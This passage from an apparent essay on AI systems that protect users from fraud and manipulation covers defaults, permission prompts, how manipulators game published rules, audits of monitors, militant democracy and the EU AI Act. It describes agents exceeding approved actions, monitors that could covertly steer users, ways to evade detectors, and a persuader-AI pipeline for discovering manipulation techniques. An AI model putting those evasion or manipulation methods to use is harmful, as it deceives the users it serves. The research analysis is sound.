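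A required choice avoids this problem and can reveal what people want. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The opt-out version therefore came much closer to people's own choices. A developer could set its defaults by requiring a sample of users to choose after a month's trial and giving everyone else what most of them picked. The result might differ by feature. BT's 6% suggests that most households would have left the web filter off, though many of them had no children to protect.

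Making it easy to opt out makes a user's decision not to do so better evidence that they want the protection, but it also makes it easier for a fraudster to talk them into turning it off. The caller in case A might say, "Your security app is stopping us from saving your money, so open the settings and I'll guide you." Android already prevents some settings changes during calls from strangers, and a protective AI could likewise prevent users from turning it off during such calls. But a user who never chose the protection has not agreed to a delay in turning it off either, so the delay should end soon after the call does. The 24 hours in the advance instruction would be too long.

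App developers can similarly try to talk users out of Apple's default, since they write part of the tracking prompt. Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues report in *ATTention Please! An Investigation of the App Tracking Transparency Permission* that Apple has rules on this text meant to keep apps from coercing people into agreeing. A protective AI can go further and write the opt-out screen itself, but it can't control what a caller says while the user reads it.

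In case B, the friend can remark in June that the warnings are silly and a bit insulting, and none of the four designs prevents the user from turning them off permanently that evening.

Tiered defaults seem the best of the four options. An accurate warning takes no choice away from users, so a developer can switch it on for those who have never thought about it, as long as they can turn it off. But the AI should block messages or payments only if the user has asked it to. This leaves a gap for people who, like the user in case A, ignore the warning and never asked for anything stronger. Banks partly fill that gap because they can already hold suspicious payments without asking customers first.

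### Why asking more often doesn't help

An AI could ask permission every time instead of relying on the user's silence. Many AI agents that work on a user's computer do this before they use a tool such as email or file search, showing buttons like "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people how they dealt with these prompts. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts stop, and only three said they read the prompts carefully.

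Sixteen people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn are too few to show how common the habit is. "Sometimes" was one of the answers, so the 13 who reported it may include people who do it rarely. When the same people used an ordinary permission system during the study, they chose "Always Allow" in only 13.3% of decisions, perhaps because a researcher was watching on a video call. But clicking "Allow" each time is not necessarily more careful if people don't read what they are allowing.

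Repeated prompts fail to produce informed consent partly because people get used to them, as they do with warnings. Most requests are harmless, so people learn that agreeing is safe. Prompts also interrupt users in the middle of a task, and agreeing is the quickest way back to it. "Always Allow" then extends one quick decision to situations the user hasn't seen. For example, someone who lets an agent search a folder of sales documents may also have let it search their private files. Li and colleagues examined 50 real work sessions from six software developers and found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had originally approved. A standing "Always Allow" would have permitted all of them without asking again.

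Their remedy is to offer permissions with limits, such as searching only within one folder, and to ask again when the agent goes beyond them. This system caught 278 of the 291 actions. Participants gave standing permission in 46.3% of decisions when it had such limits, and the system could approve 41.9% of actions without a new prompt. In this small test, run by the system's designers, participants were asked less often and kept more control.

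A protective AI could borrow this idea for messages it has flagged. If its only options are "show this message" and "always trust this sender", an irritated user will eventually choose the second, and the AI will ignore whatever the sender does next. It could instead offer to stop flagging the sender's messages unless they ask for money. In case B, the AI would then stop commenting on the friend's opinions but would still warn the user if the friend proposed a large gift.

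### Children and people with impaired judgment

Defaults for children can be stricter, since children are less able to judge a stranger's motives. In 2026, after demands from Ofcom, Snapchat agreed to block strangers by default from contacting children (CARE, 2026). This strong measure does little harm when it blocks a well-meaning stranger, because a child seldom needs to hear from strangers on Snapchat.

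Deciding who may switch such a protection off is harder. Usually a parent should, but sometimes the parent is the danger, and a child abused at home may need one of the support sites that British filters blocked. The officials and companies who discussed overblocking in Britain agreed to exempt ChildLine and other emergency services for young people. A child's protective AI needs a similar list of exemptions that parents can't edit.

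The AI also has to know that the user is a child. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that Ofcom thinks companies should not rely solely on behaviour to guess a user's age. An AI would have even less justification for guessing from someone's messages that they were confused or easily led. English law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and developers should too. Switching on blocking for everyone over 75 would protect some people with dementia, but it would insult millions of people who do not have it.

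Someone in the early stages of dementia can choose a stricter tier while they still understand what it does. Once they no longer understand it, their failure to opt out is not evidence of what they want. Whoever makes decisions for them should then pick the least restrictive setting that protects them as well as a stricter one would, and review it regularly. The decision-maker should not be able to change the settings unobserved, because relatives and carers sometimes commit the fraud themselves.

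### The provider's interest in the default

The company that sets a default often gains or loses money from it. Kollnig and colleagues cite reports that Apple's tracking prompt cost leading technology companies around $10 billion and greatly increased Apple's share of advertising on iPhones. One suggested reason is that Apple's tracking may not meet Apple's definition of tracking, in which case the prompt would restrict its competitors but not Apple.

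Apple gained and fraud complaints fell, so a default can benefit both its provider and users. But users can't tell from the default itself which of the two it mainly benefits, and many will take it as advice either way. The provider's own interests could also shape how a protective AI defines manipulation. A shop that supplied one might have it flag every other shop's false countdown timers but treat its own as helpful reminders.

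Incentives can also lead a company to protect too little. Customers complain about false positives, but those who lose money to a fraudster may never learn that a stronger setting existed. Outsiders could better judge a company's choice of default if the company published how many users keep each default, how many change it after an intervention, and how often those interventions are mistaken. Sky published the first figure when it was favorable but did not publish the other two.

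## Telling users how the protection works without helping manipulators

Figures on mistakes and opt-outs would help outsiders judge a protective AI and give manipulators very little. A description of what the AI looks for is more useful to users and manipulators alike. Users need it to give informed consent and to notice the AI's mistakes, but a manipulator who reads it learns what to avoid. If the AI announces that it flags callers who demand a transfer within the hour, the caller in case A can ask for the money by this evening instead.

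### How manipulators adapt to a published rule

Computer scientists call this problem "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school, so a school might use it to choose pupils. But once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

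Their model is a game with two moves. The defender publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting messages, and the sender then decides whether to change the message. The sender gains 1 point if the message is accepted and loses 1 if it is rejected, so getting a rejected message accepted is worth 2 points. Changing the message also loses the sender points, so the sender will do it only if that loss is less than 2. The defender's best rule makes the fewest mistakes after senders have adapted, and it may not be the rule that best fits the messages they send today.

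A manipulator may lose something other than money by making a change. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. A spammer loses almost nothing by making a post longer or shorter, but removing the link or phone number defeats its purpose. In simulations with spammers who adapted, a filter designed around what they would lose by each change beat a standard one, even when they adapted only a little and the estimates of their losses were partly wrong.

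An invented example shows when publishing a rule helps. Suppose sellers send users 100 offers that hide a recurring fee and 900 honest ones. On average, a seller earns £2 from a deceptive offer that reaches the user, 60p from an honest one that does, and nothing from an offer the AI stops. The developer can use a wording rule, which stops offers with phrases like "last chance", or a price rule, which stops offers that don't state the full cost. If the developer keeps the rule secret, either rule stops 80 of the deceptive offers and 45 of the honest ones.

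If the developer publishes the wording rule, a deceptive seller can rewrite the offer for 10p and still make £1.90. The price rule is harder to get round, because the seller has to reveal the fee and then earns only 60p. That is still more than the average of 40p the seller would earn by hiding the fee, which works one time in five. Most honest sellers also adjust their offers to whichever rule they have read.

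| Rule | Deceptive offers that reach users | Honest offers that the AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| Wording rule, secret | 20 | 45 |
| Wording rule, published | 100 | 9 |
| Price rule, secret | 20 | 45 |
| Price rule, published | 0 | 9 |

Let d be what a deceptive offer earns if it gets through, h what an honest one earns, and t the share of deceptive offers that the AI stops. Publishing the price rule makes sellers honest if h > (1 − t)·d. If the AI stopped only 60% of deceptive offers, hiding the fee would earn 80p on average, and sellers would keep hiding it. Publishing a rule therefore works best when the AI can enforce it reliably.

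*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) similarly distinguishes features that cause an outcome from features that are only correlated with it. Stating the price makes an offer more honest, but deleting "last chance" only makes it look that way.

The caller in case A can't switch to an honest request, because nobody would move their savings for someone who admitted to being a stranger. Publishing a rule won't make this caller honest, but it does little harm if the rule depends on something the caller can't easily fake, such as the bank's confirmation that it made the call.

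In case B, suppose the friend reads that the AI looks for attempts to separate users from their older friends. The friend might stop making such attempts, which would help the user even if the friend's motives stayed the same. But the friend could also make them only in person, where the AI can't hear.

A developer rarely knows how hard evasion is, but can try to measure it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya that measured how hard they found it to change their behaviour. Decision rules that took this difficulty into account held up better when people tried to game them. However, finding the best possible rule is computationally intractable in general, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026).

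### What secrecy costs honest people

Secrecy can also make the defender's own decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that expects applicants to game its rule, sets a stricter rule to compensate, and keeps that rule secret. Applicants have to guess the rule from other applicants' results. In simulations based on 20,222 real loan applications, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few other results, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096.

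The errors arose because a stricter rule requires even good applicants to improve their applications, and those who don't know the rule may improve the wrong things. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true details. But the lender had refused nearly everyone she knew, so she changed her details, and it refused her too. People with few contacts were especially disadvantaged because they had less information about the rule.

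Strict rules burden honest people even when the rules are public. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), anyone who scores at least 50 deserves to pass, and people can inflate their scores a little. Publishing a pass mark of 52 sorts everyone correctly, but people who honestly score 50 or 51 have to make an extra effort to get the pass they deserve.

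Unlike a lender, a protective AI benefits when a fraudster guesses wrong. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced the lender's errors. Their results are therefore mainly a reason to tell honest senders what the AI expects. A plumber who knows that payment requests need an invoice number can include one, rather than wait for money that may never come.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

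In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who follow this principle publish how a cipher works, let outsiders look for flaws, and keep only the key secret.

Part of the case against secrecy applies to a protective AI, whose developer can't count on keeping its rules hidden because employees talk and manipulators can test which messages work. Hardt and colleagues conclude that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", although they accept that some classifiers may need it. Secrecy can also hide failure from the defender. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* points out that a social media platform may take years to discover that foreign actors have gamed its ranking of posts.

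The advance instruction for case A nearly meets Kerckhoffs's standard, because a fraudster who has read every clause still has to keep the user convinced for an hour after the call ends. The £500 limit works a little like a key, since each user can choose a different limit and change it if a fraudster learns it.

The comparison with ciphers is weaker for an AI that judges what people write. A good cipher has too many keys for anyone to try them all, and a nearly correct key is useless. But a manipulator can try hundreds of wordings on the AI in an afternoon, and a message nearly as persuasive as the original is often enough.

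The comparison fails for human weaknesses because someone who loses a key can replace it within minutes, but a user can't simply get rid of their loneliness or fear of poverty once a manipulator has discovered it. Many people also share these weaknesses, so a method that works on one user will probably work on others. A developer should therefore be more willing to publish the AI's rules than anything it has learned about which messages influence its users.

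### Spam filters and search rankings

Google has spent decades fighting people who adapt to its rules, and it still keeps many of those rules secret. In January 2026 it asked a court to pause an order that would make it share data with competitors, including a "spam score" for each web page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit by Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search: "Fighting spam depends on obscurity". She warned that spammers who obtained the scores could pick out websites that Google trusts, buy or hack them, and fill them with spam.

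Google had a commercial reason to say this, because the order would also help its competitors. Still, the attack Reid describes is plausible. Spammers would only have to change the address of the same spam, and publishing a rule is dangerous when such an easy disguise can get around it.

Google's announcements of spam updates reveal very little. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), Google announced its third spam update of the year in August, saying that it applied worldwide and to all languages and might take a few days. If Google has to keep revising its defences this often, secrecy probably protects it only for a while.

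Google tells the owner of a penalised website more than it tells the public. According to PPC Land, when a human reviewer penalises a site, Google records the penalty in an online account the owner can check. The owner can then fix the problem and ask for another review. Google can therefore tell an honest owner about a penalty and offer an appeal without revealing how its automatic filters work.

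Explaining a penalty can also expose whoever complained. Search Engine Roundtable's *New* (2026) reports that Google, citing regulations, began sending the text of spam reports to the owners of the reported sites. After a backlash, Google said it would not process reports containing personally identifying information. A protective AI would face the same difficulty in case B if the user's sister had raised the concern and the friend asked why the AI had flagged a message.

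Keeping to a filter's published limits does not guarantee that messages will get through. The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022 because Gmail had been sending its fundraising emails to spam folders. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* (2026), the committee alleged that its spam rate was within the limits Google suggests, and that the problem stopped once it sued. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case and ruled that Google is not a "common carrier", like an airline, under California law. The committee's allegations may be wrong, but senders and the public have no good way to tell political bias from an ordinary spam decision if they can't see how the filter works.

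### What to disclose, and to whom

A developer doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can give different people different information.

| Information | Who needs it | What a manipulator gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| That the protection exists | The user, the public and people who contact the user | A reason to ask the user to switch it off, or to look for someone without it |
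| That it has just acted | The user, and an honest speaker whose message it has stopped | Confirmation that this attempt failed |
| Why it acted | The user, and the blocked speaker in general terms | A hint about what to change |
| The general rules | The user before consenting, honest senders and the public | A list of tactics to avoid, which matters little if avoiding them requires honesty |
| The exact thresholds and the model | An independent auditor, and the user for any limits they set themselves | A way to test messages until one gets through |

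The user has the strongest claim to an explanation, but in case A the caller may ask them to read the screen aloud. The AI should therefore give reasons that still help the user even if the caller hears them. "Ring the number on your card before you pay" does not help a fraudster, but "this caller has used four of the six phrases on my list" would help them revise the script. The AI can explain its suspicions in more detail after the call.

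An AI can withhold a threshold and still pass the disclosure test. Users who know that the AI keeps some details back, and why, will have little reason to feel betrayed when they learn there was a threshold. They would have good reason to feel betrayed if the AI had told them it only looked for fraud while it was also screening political messages.

An honest speaker mainly needs to know that something has stopped their message and how to get it reviewed. With the user's permission, the AI could tell the plumber that a payment is on hold for up to an hour and that nobody has accused them of anything. A fraudster would learn from the same notice that the attempt had run into trouble, but would have realized that anyway when no money arrived. When the AI moves messages to a folder, it could send these notices once a day, which would slow down anyone testing different wordings.

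In case B, the user may not want the friend to know that an AI is reading their messages. But the friend has some claim to know, since the AI is reading the friend's words too. A general notice that the user has a protective AI, like the beeps Android plays during a call it is checking, is more respectful to both people than a detailed report on the friend.

### Checking the protector

Everything so far assumes that the AI and its developer act in the user's interest. If they don't, a monitor could steer its users, who might never notice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues described their own monitor as a second layer of persuasion. They therefore want independent audits as a minimum requirement and insist that the monitor should run on the user's own device.

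They argue for keeping the monitor on the device, first because it has to read every turn of a conversation. They cite a survey in which 82% of people rated conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive. The monitor's records could also reveal whom to target. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of the steered recommendations (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation (−0.33). The researchers measured trust only afterwards, so the experience may have affected it. But a company with records of many such conversations could probably work out which users were easiest to steer, and users cannot replace these weaknesses.

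Their own prototype did not meet this standard. It sent conversations to a classifier that the researchers hosted, partly because participants' computers varied so much. They chose a model that anyone can download, so that a smaller version might later run locally, but they have not shown that a smaller one would work as well.

If the AI runs on the user's device, a manipulator can install the same AI and test messages on it in private. A developer running the AI on its own servers might notice someone submitting a thousand versions of one message. The user's privacy probably outweighs this risk, especially when the AI reads months of conversation, as in case B. But the developer then has to assume that every serious manipulator has a copy, which is very close to Kerckhoffs's assumption about the enemy.

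Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept their monitor independent of the chatbot's owner because a company has little incentive to let its chatbot expose the chatbot's own manipulation. But a separate monitor can still serve a company's interests over the user's. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (Pasquale and Carter, 2025) considers AI agents that would read privacy terms for consumers and reject the ones they dislike. Pasquale and Carter expect companies that profit from personal data to respond by promoting lenient agents of their own. Such an agent could play down the risks of bad terms, or collect data itself on the pretext of explaining them. App stores run by companies with similar interests could rank the stricter agents lower.

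Pasquale and Carter suggest that governments could license these agents and require proof that they are unbiased, treat them as fiduciaries, or provide agents themselves. They also suggest making providers disclose conflicts of interest before a consumer signs up, but concede that this may achieve little, since consumers who don't read privacy terms are unlikely to read disclosures either. Someone other than the user therefore has to do much of the checking.

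An auditor could test the AI for bias with pairs of messages. It might send the AI the same misleading offer twice, once from the AI provider's own shop and once from a competitor, and see whether the AI flags both. It could do the same with political appeals from opposite sides, or with invitations from a new religious movement and an established church. These tests don't require access to anyone's private conversations. The auditor can see the exact thresholds for flagging a message in confidence, and publish only the error rates and any bias it finds.

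Audits also have to test the AI under realistic conditions. The classifier that Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose agreed with their script 92% of the time when they were comparing models, but only about 80% of the time during the experiment. A developer that published only the first figure would make its product look better than it is. An update to the AI can make an audit out of date, so the auditor needs to repeat it. Somebody other than the developer should choose the auditor.

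### Looking for manipulation techniques in advance

A protective AI that learns only from past attacks will always be somewhat behind. Some AI safety researchers have proposed using AI to discover manipulation techniques before anyone uses them on the public. In one version, a "persuader" AI tries to convince volunteers of true and false claims. An "analyst" AI looks for techniques that appear more often when the claim is false, and describes them in terms that people can check. A "detector" AI then learns to recognise those techniques, and the persuader has to find new ones.

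If this works, the detector stays ahead of ordinary manipulators. It might be able to show a user, for example, that speakers in similar conversations used a certain technique three times as often for false claims as for true ones. The persuader would also have a reason to look for methods that work only for true claims, such as pointing to evidence the listener can verify, because the detector would learn to treat them as a good sign. There is already some evidence that varied examples help, since they made Jiang and colleagues' detectors much better at spotting a hidden sales goal.

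The project risks producing a collection of effective manipulation techniques that fraudsters, advertisers and autocrats would want. Critics compare it to "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Software engineers who search for weaknesses in their own products can fix a flaw before announcing it, but nobody can update human psychology in the same way. A detector protects only the people who use it, and teaching everyone else to resist a technique means telling manipulators about it too.

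One reply is that the most dangerous techniques might be too difficult for people to use. Humans have been deceiving each other and learning to resist deception for a very long time, so any method that still worked on nearly everyone might require more skill than people have. This is speculative, and it gives no reason to think that AI systems couldn't use such techniques.

The risk seems easiest to justify for techniques that manipulators already use or are about to discover. A developer could use the persuader to produce new versions of known bank frauds, train the detector on them and publish general advice about what to check. It would keep the persuader and the most effective scripts private. But if the detector runs on people's phones, anyone who tests it patiently would still learn something about what it detects.

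The method also needs claims whose truth the researchers already know. For example, they know whether a caller is from the bank, so they can tell which techniques go with lying about it. But they don't know whether joining the movement in case B would be good for the user, so they have no correct answers to train a detector to tell the friend's good arguments from the bad ones.

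## Restraint towards opponents who accept none

A protective AI that refuses to lie, explains itself and submits to audits may face a manipulator who does none of these things. Democracies have a similar problem with parties that use free speech and free elections to gain the power to abolish both. "Militant democracy" is the theory that a democracy may restrict such parties to survive. It is the most developed account of what a defender may do when its opponent rejects the rules the defender follows.

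### Loewenstein's case for fighting back

The theory comes from Karl Loewenstein, a constitutional lawyer who left Germany after the Nazis took power. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he argued that fascism was a technique for winning power, not an ideology. Fascist parties aroused people's emotions with propaganda, uniforms and private armies, while claiming every right that democracies grant ordinary parties. Democracies allowed this because refusing seemed to betray their own principles.

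Loewenstein did not think a democracy could win by stirring up emotions of its own, since constitutional government "can appeal only to reason". A protective AI is in much the same position when a caller frightens its user. Loewenstein wanted to outlaw the technique. *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, the second half of his article, surveys such laws, including British restrictions on provocative marches and measures in Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands that took parliamentary seats away from representatives of subversive parties. He conceded that laws cannot kill an idea, as Germany found when it banned socialism from 1878 to 1890. But he saw no evidence that a mere technique was irresistible once people recognised and fought it.

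This suggests that a protective AI should act against tactics and leave opinions alone. Loewenstein himself did not observe this distinction. He praised laws that punished people for disparaging democratic institutions, and a French bill that made the author of a malicious statement liable for damages even if the statement was true. He admitted that the border between slander and justified criticism was "exceedingly dim". He was also willing to defend democracy "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

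He relied on fascist methods being so standardised that lawmakers could copy each other's countermeasures. An AI that rewrites its approach for every target would be much harder to legislate against.

### When the tolerant may stop tolerating

Karl Popper was more cautious in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His "paradox of tolerance" is that unlimited tolerance destroys itself, because the intolerant will use it to destroy the tolerant. But in the same note he calls suppression "most unwise" as long as rational argument and public opinion can keep the intolerant in check. Cato Unbound's *Tolerance and the Fate of Democracies* (2020) therefore reads Popper as advising democracies to start by tolerating even antidemocratic speech. Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* points out that he barely returned to the paradox.

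Popper wanted to keep the right to use force against opponents who refuse to argue. Deeshaa's *Karl Popper on the Limits of Tolerance* (2015) quotes his warning that these opponents' leaders may dismiss rational argument as "deceptive", tell their followers not to listen to it, and train them to respond with violence. The caller in case A comes close to this by keeping the user from ringing the bank. But an AI that hid the friend's letters in case B would also be stopping someone from hearing arguments because it considered them deceptive, which Popper saw as a mark of the intolerant.

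In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls thought that an intolerant sect has no right to complain when others deny it a freedom that it would deny them, but that this alone does not entitle them to suppress it. He would let the tolerant restrict the sect's freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. Otherwise, he expected life under a just constitution to make the sect more tolerant over time, unless it was already very strong or growing too fast.

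The same separation helps with manipulators. A liar has little ground to complain if a protective AI interrupts them, but the user may still want to hear the liar out, and the liar's bad behaviour does not cancel the user's claim to do so.

### How German law does it

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, provides for militant democracy. Article 21 makes a party unconstitutional if its aims or its adherents' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the country's existence. Only the federal government or either chamber of parliament can apply for a ban, and only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one (Tageblatt, *Debatte über AfD-Verbot*, 2026). The court has banned two parties in 75 years, a successor to the Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

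Two attempts to ban Germany's far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) failed. Theil (2017) explains in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* that the first, begun in 2001, collapsed chiefly because the intelligence services had informants high up in the party. If some of a party's leaders work for the state, a court cannot be sure whose views it is judging. A protective AI would spoil its own evidence in the same way if it replied to the friend in the user's name to draw out something incriminating.

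The second attempt reached a judgment. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) explains that the judges found the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, and was working systematically towards this. They still refused to ban it, because a ban requires "specific and weighty indications" that the party could succeed, a criterion lawyers call potentiality. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members, had never established itself permanently in a state parliament, and could find no coalition partners.

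This departed from the court's 1956 ruling that it could ban the Communists even if they had no prospect of achieving their aims in the foreseeable future. The headnotes to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) call a ban the democratic state's sharpest weapon against an organised enemy, "albeit a double-edged one".

Parliament then added a milder measure. Since 2017 the court has been able to exclude a party with unconstitutional aims from public funding, without evidence that the party might achieve them. In 2024 it excluded the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years. German law now requires less evidence of danger for a less drastic measure.

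Unlike the NPD, the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) could clearly win power. Chronicle.lu's *Germany's AfD in push to appoint 1st-ever state premier in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) reports that the party leads national polls and won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. The state parliament is due to vote on 8 December on making Ulrich Siegmund the AfD's first state premier. A ban would therefore depend mainly on whether the AfD as a whole is working to undermine the constitutional order.

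The courts have not settled whether Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) as a whole may be classed as confirmed extremist. Germany's domestic intelligence service classes the party's Saxony-Anhalt branch as extremist. But in February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne announced that the service may not, for now, class the whole party as confirmed extremist (Verwaltungsgericht Köln, press release, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen*, 2026). The main hearing will start on 10 March (Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, *Verwaltungsgericht Köln will im März über AfD-Einstufung verhandeln*, 2026).

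*AfD-Regierungschef?* (Gaugele, 2026) reports that nobody had applied for a ban on the AfD by early December, although the federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, wanted a systematic examination of the case for one. *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (n-tv, 2026) describes an open letter in which at least 1,051 lawyers demanded that proceedings begin at once. But Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the idea unwise and said a ban had no chance, according to *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (n-tv, 2026).

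The two parties show why a drastic measure is hard to time. The NPD was too weak for a ban to be necessary, while the AfD has so many voters that a ban would be explosive. A protective AI has the same difficulty in case B. In January the friend has hardly any influence over the user, so a strong response looks absurd. By September the influence is obvious, but the user now agrees with the friend.

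### What the critics fear

Those in power usually decide who counts as an enemy of democracy, and they may misuse the label. Loewenstein's own examples illustrate this. He cited Lithuanian laws among democracy's defences, though he had classed Lithuania as authoritarian in the first half of the article. He also mentioned Estonia's constitutional reform with approval. Estonia's leader, Konstantin Päts, had declared an emergency in 1934 to stop a far-right movement from winning an election, and then banned every other party too.

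Established democracies have also abused the idea of militant democracy. e-flux's *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises the historian Udi Greenberg's argument that the idea influenced the American government during the Second World War, when it detained Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin American citizens in camps as a precaution. These people were not an organised party with a programme, and a government that treats prevention as a sufficient reason can define its enemies by who they are.

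German law tries to limit such vagueness. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court confined the "free democratic basic order" to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, so a party can attack many existing policies without attacking that order. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, still sees a conservatism in Loewenstein's theory that can harm democracy. Someone defending current institutions may mistake people who want to change them for people who want to destroy them. A protective AI would make the same mistake if it used filters that might have silenced early abolitionists.

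Banning a party can also harm the democracy the ban is meant to protect. In Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, the legal scholar Frauke Rostalski warns that citizens could lose trust in the state if it excludes the AfD instead of defeating its arguments, while the concerns that attract voters would remain. The Bavarian politician Markus Söder fears that ban proceedings would make the party a martyr. In a poll from May 2026, 47% of Germans opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

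In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), the political theorist Alexander Kirshner argues that even antidemocrats have a legitimate claim to take part in politics. In his view, defenders of democracy may stop them from violating other people's right to take part, but may not try to purge politics of bad opinions. Defenders should also accept that restricting anyone's participation is a democratic loss, even when it is justified, and work towards ending the restriction. A ruler can still act in bad faith under these limits, but outsiders can check whom the excluded people were preventing from taking part and whether the government has any plan to let them back in.

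### What carries over to a protective AI

| Part of the theory | In a democracy | In a protective AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of danger | Bad aims are not enough for a ban, since the party must also have some chance of success | A manipulative message is not enough for a block if the user is plainly unmoved by it |
| Independent judge | One body applies for a ban and a court decides | The AI can raise the alarm, but a bank or outside reviewer confirms any lasting block |
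| Least means | Argument and ordinary criminal law come before a ban | A question, warning or short delay comes before a block |
| Restored rights | The exclusion from funding lasts six years | Delays expire, and a blocked sender can ask for a review |
| Who loses freedom | Mainly the party that threatens other people | With a filter, largely the user whom the AI is protecting |

The threshold is the most useful part. A user who is laughing at a clumsy fraudster doesn't need the AI to cut off the call, however malicious the caller's plans are. The 1956 standard, which left out the chance of success, works well enough for spam filters because hiding a hopeless fraud in a folder harms nobody, but it would be a poor standard for ending conversations.

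German law offers limited guidance on choosing the least restrictive means, because the court does not apply the principle of proportionality to party bans. Once a party meets the conditions in Article 21, the court need not consider whether a milder measure would be enough. A protective AI makes thousands of smaller decisions and needs to consider milder measures each time.

The comparison does not hold for the last row of the table. When a state bans a party or breaks up a private army, it restrains the people making the threat in order to protect everyone else. When an AI filters a user's messages, the manipulator loses one reader and can write to somebody else, but the user the AI is meant to protect loses control over what they read.

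Party bans also take a choice away from voters, but their defenders can appeal to the rights of the minorities whom the party would persecute, and so don't have to argue that voters are better off without that choice. The user in case A mostly endangers their own savings, so an AI that overrules them can't appeal to the rights of others. It needs the user's advance consent or some other answer to the charge of paternalism.

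### Restraining manipulators instead

Militant democracy therefore supports having society restrain manipulators collectively, much as Christiano's majority would suppress the unscrupulous, rather than making the protective AI more aggressive and less scrupulous.

The European Union has begun to do this. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits AI systems that manipulate people, but only if several conditions hold together:

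- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. Companies can be liable even if they meant no harm, since the effect on behaviour is enough, and the Act's preamble also covers harm that accumulates over time. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

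The harm condition excludes many cases. The shop assistant described earlier exploited a customer's economic situation when it used their tight finances as a reason for them to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. But a regulator might doubt that losing $270 counts as significant harm, even if the shop did this to 100,000 customers. A protective AI that used invented statistics to scare its user off a fraudulent call could also escape the condition, because the user would have kept their savings. The AI therefore still needs its own rule against lying, whatever the law prohibits.

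The human caller in case A commits fraud, which was illegal long before the AI Act. If the caller were an AI, the Act would probably apply, but a criminal gang abroad is unlikely to comply. The ban does not cover the human friend in case B. It might cover a movement that used an AI companion to recruit people, if a regulator could show that joining was a significant harm and that the companion's techniques, rather than its arguments, had led people to join.

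Enforcement has started slowly. The bans have applied since February 2025, but authorities could not impose fines until that August, and many member states missed the deadline for naming them. No regulator had announced a fine under Article 5 by the end of 2025. So far, the Act may have had its clearest effect on established companies, which have lawyers and could lose revenue to fines.

The deposits that Christiano suggested could deter people whom regulators will never find. Suppose a fraudster makes £5,000 from one call in 500, or £10 per call on average. If every unknown caller has to put down £50 and the fraudster loses it on 40% of calls, lost deposits cost the fraudster an average of £20 per call, and the fraud is no longer profitable. If honest callers lose their deposit to mistaken complaints once in 200 calls, they lose an average of 25p per call. In general, a deposit D deters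 fraud when q·D is greater than s·g, where q is the chance that the fraudster loses the deposit, s the chance that the fraud works and g the gain if it does.

These figures are invented, and a fraudster with a stolen phone would risk someone else's deposit. The alternative is to hold liable the companies that carry the calls, host the adverts or transfer the money, since they are easy to find and can afford good detectors. Britain already makes banks reimburse many victims. However, a company that has to pay for every fraud it lets through but not for the honest messages it blocks will block too many, so senders need a right to appeal.

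### Whether restraint is a weakness

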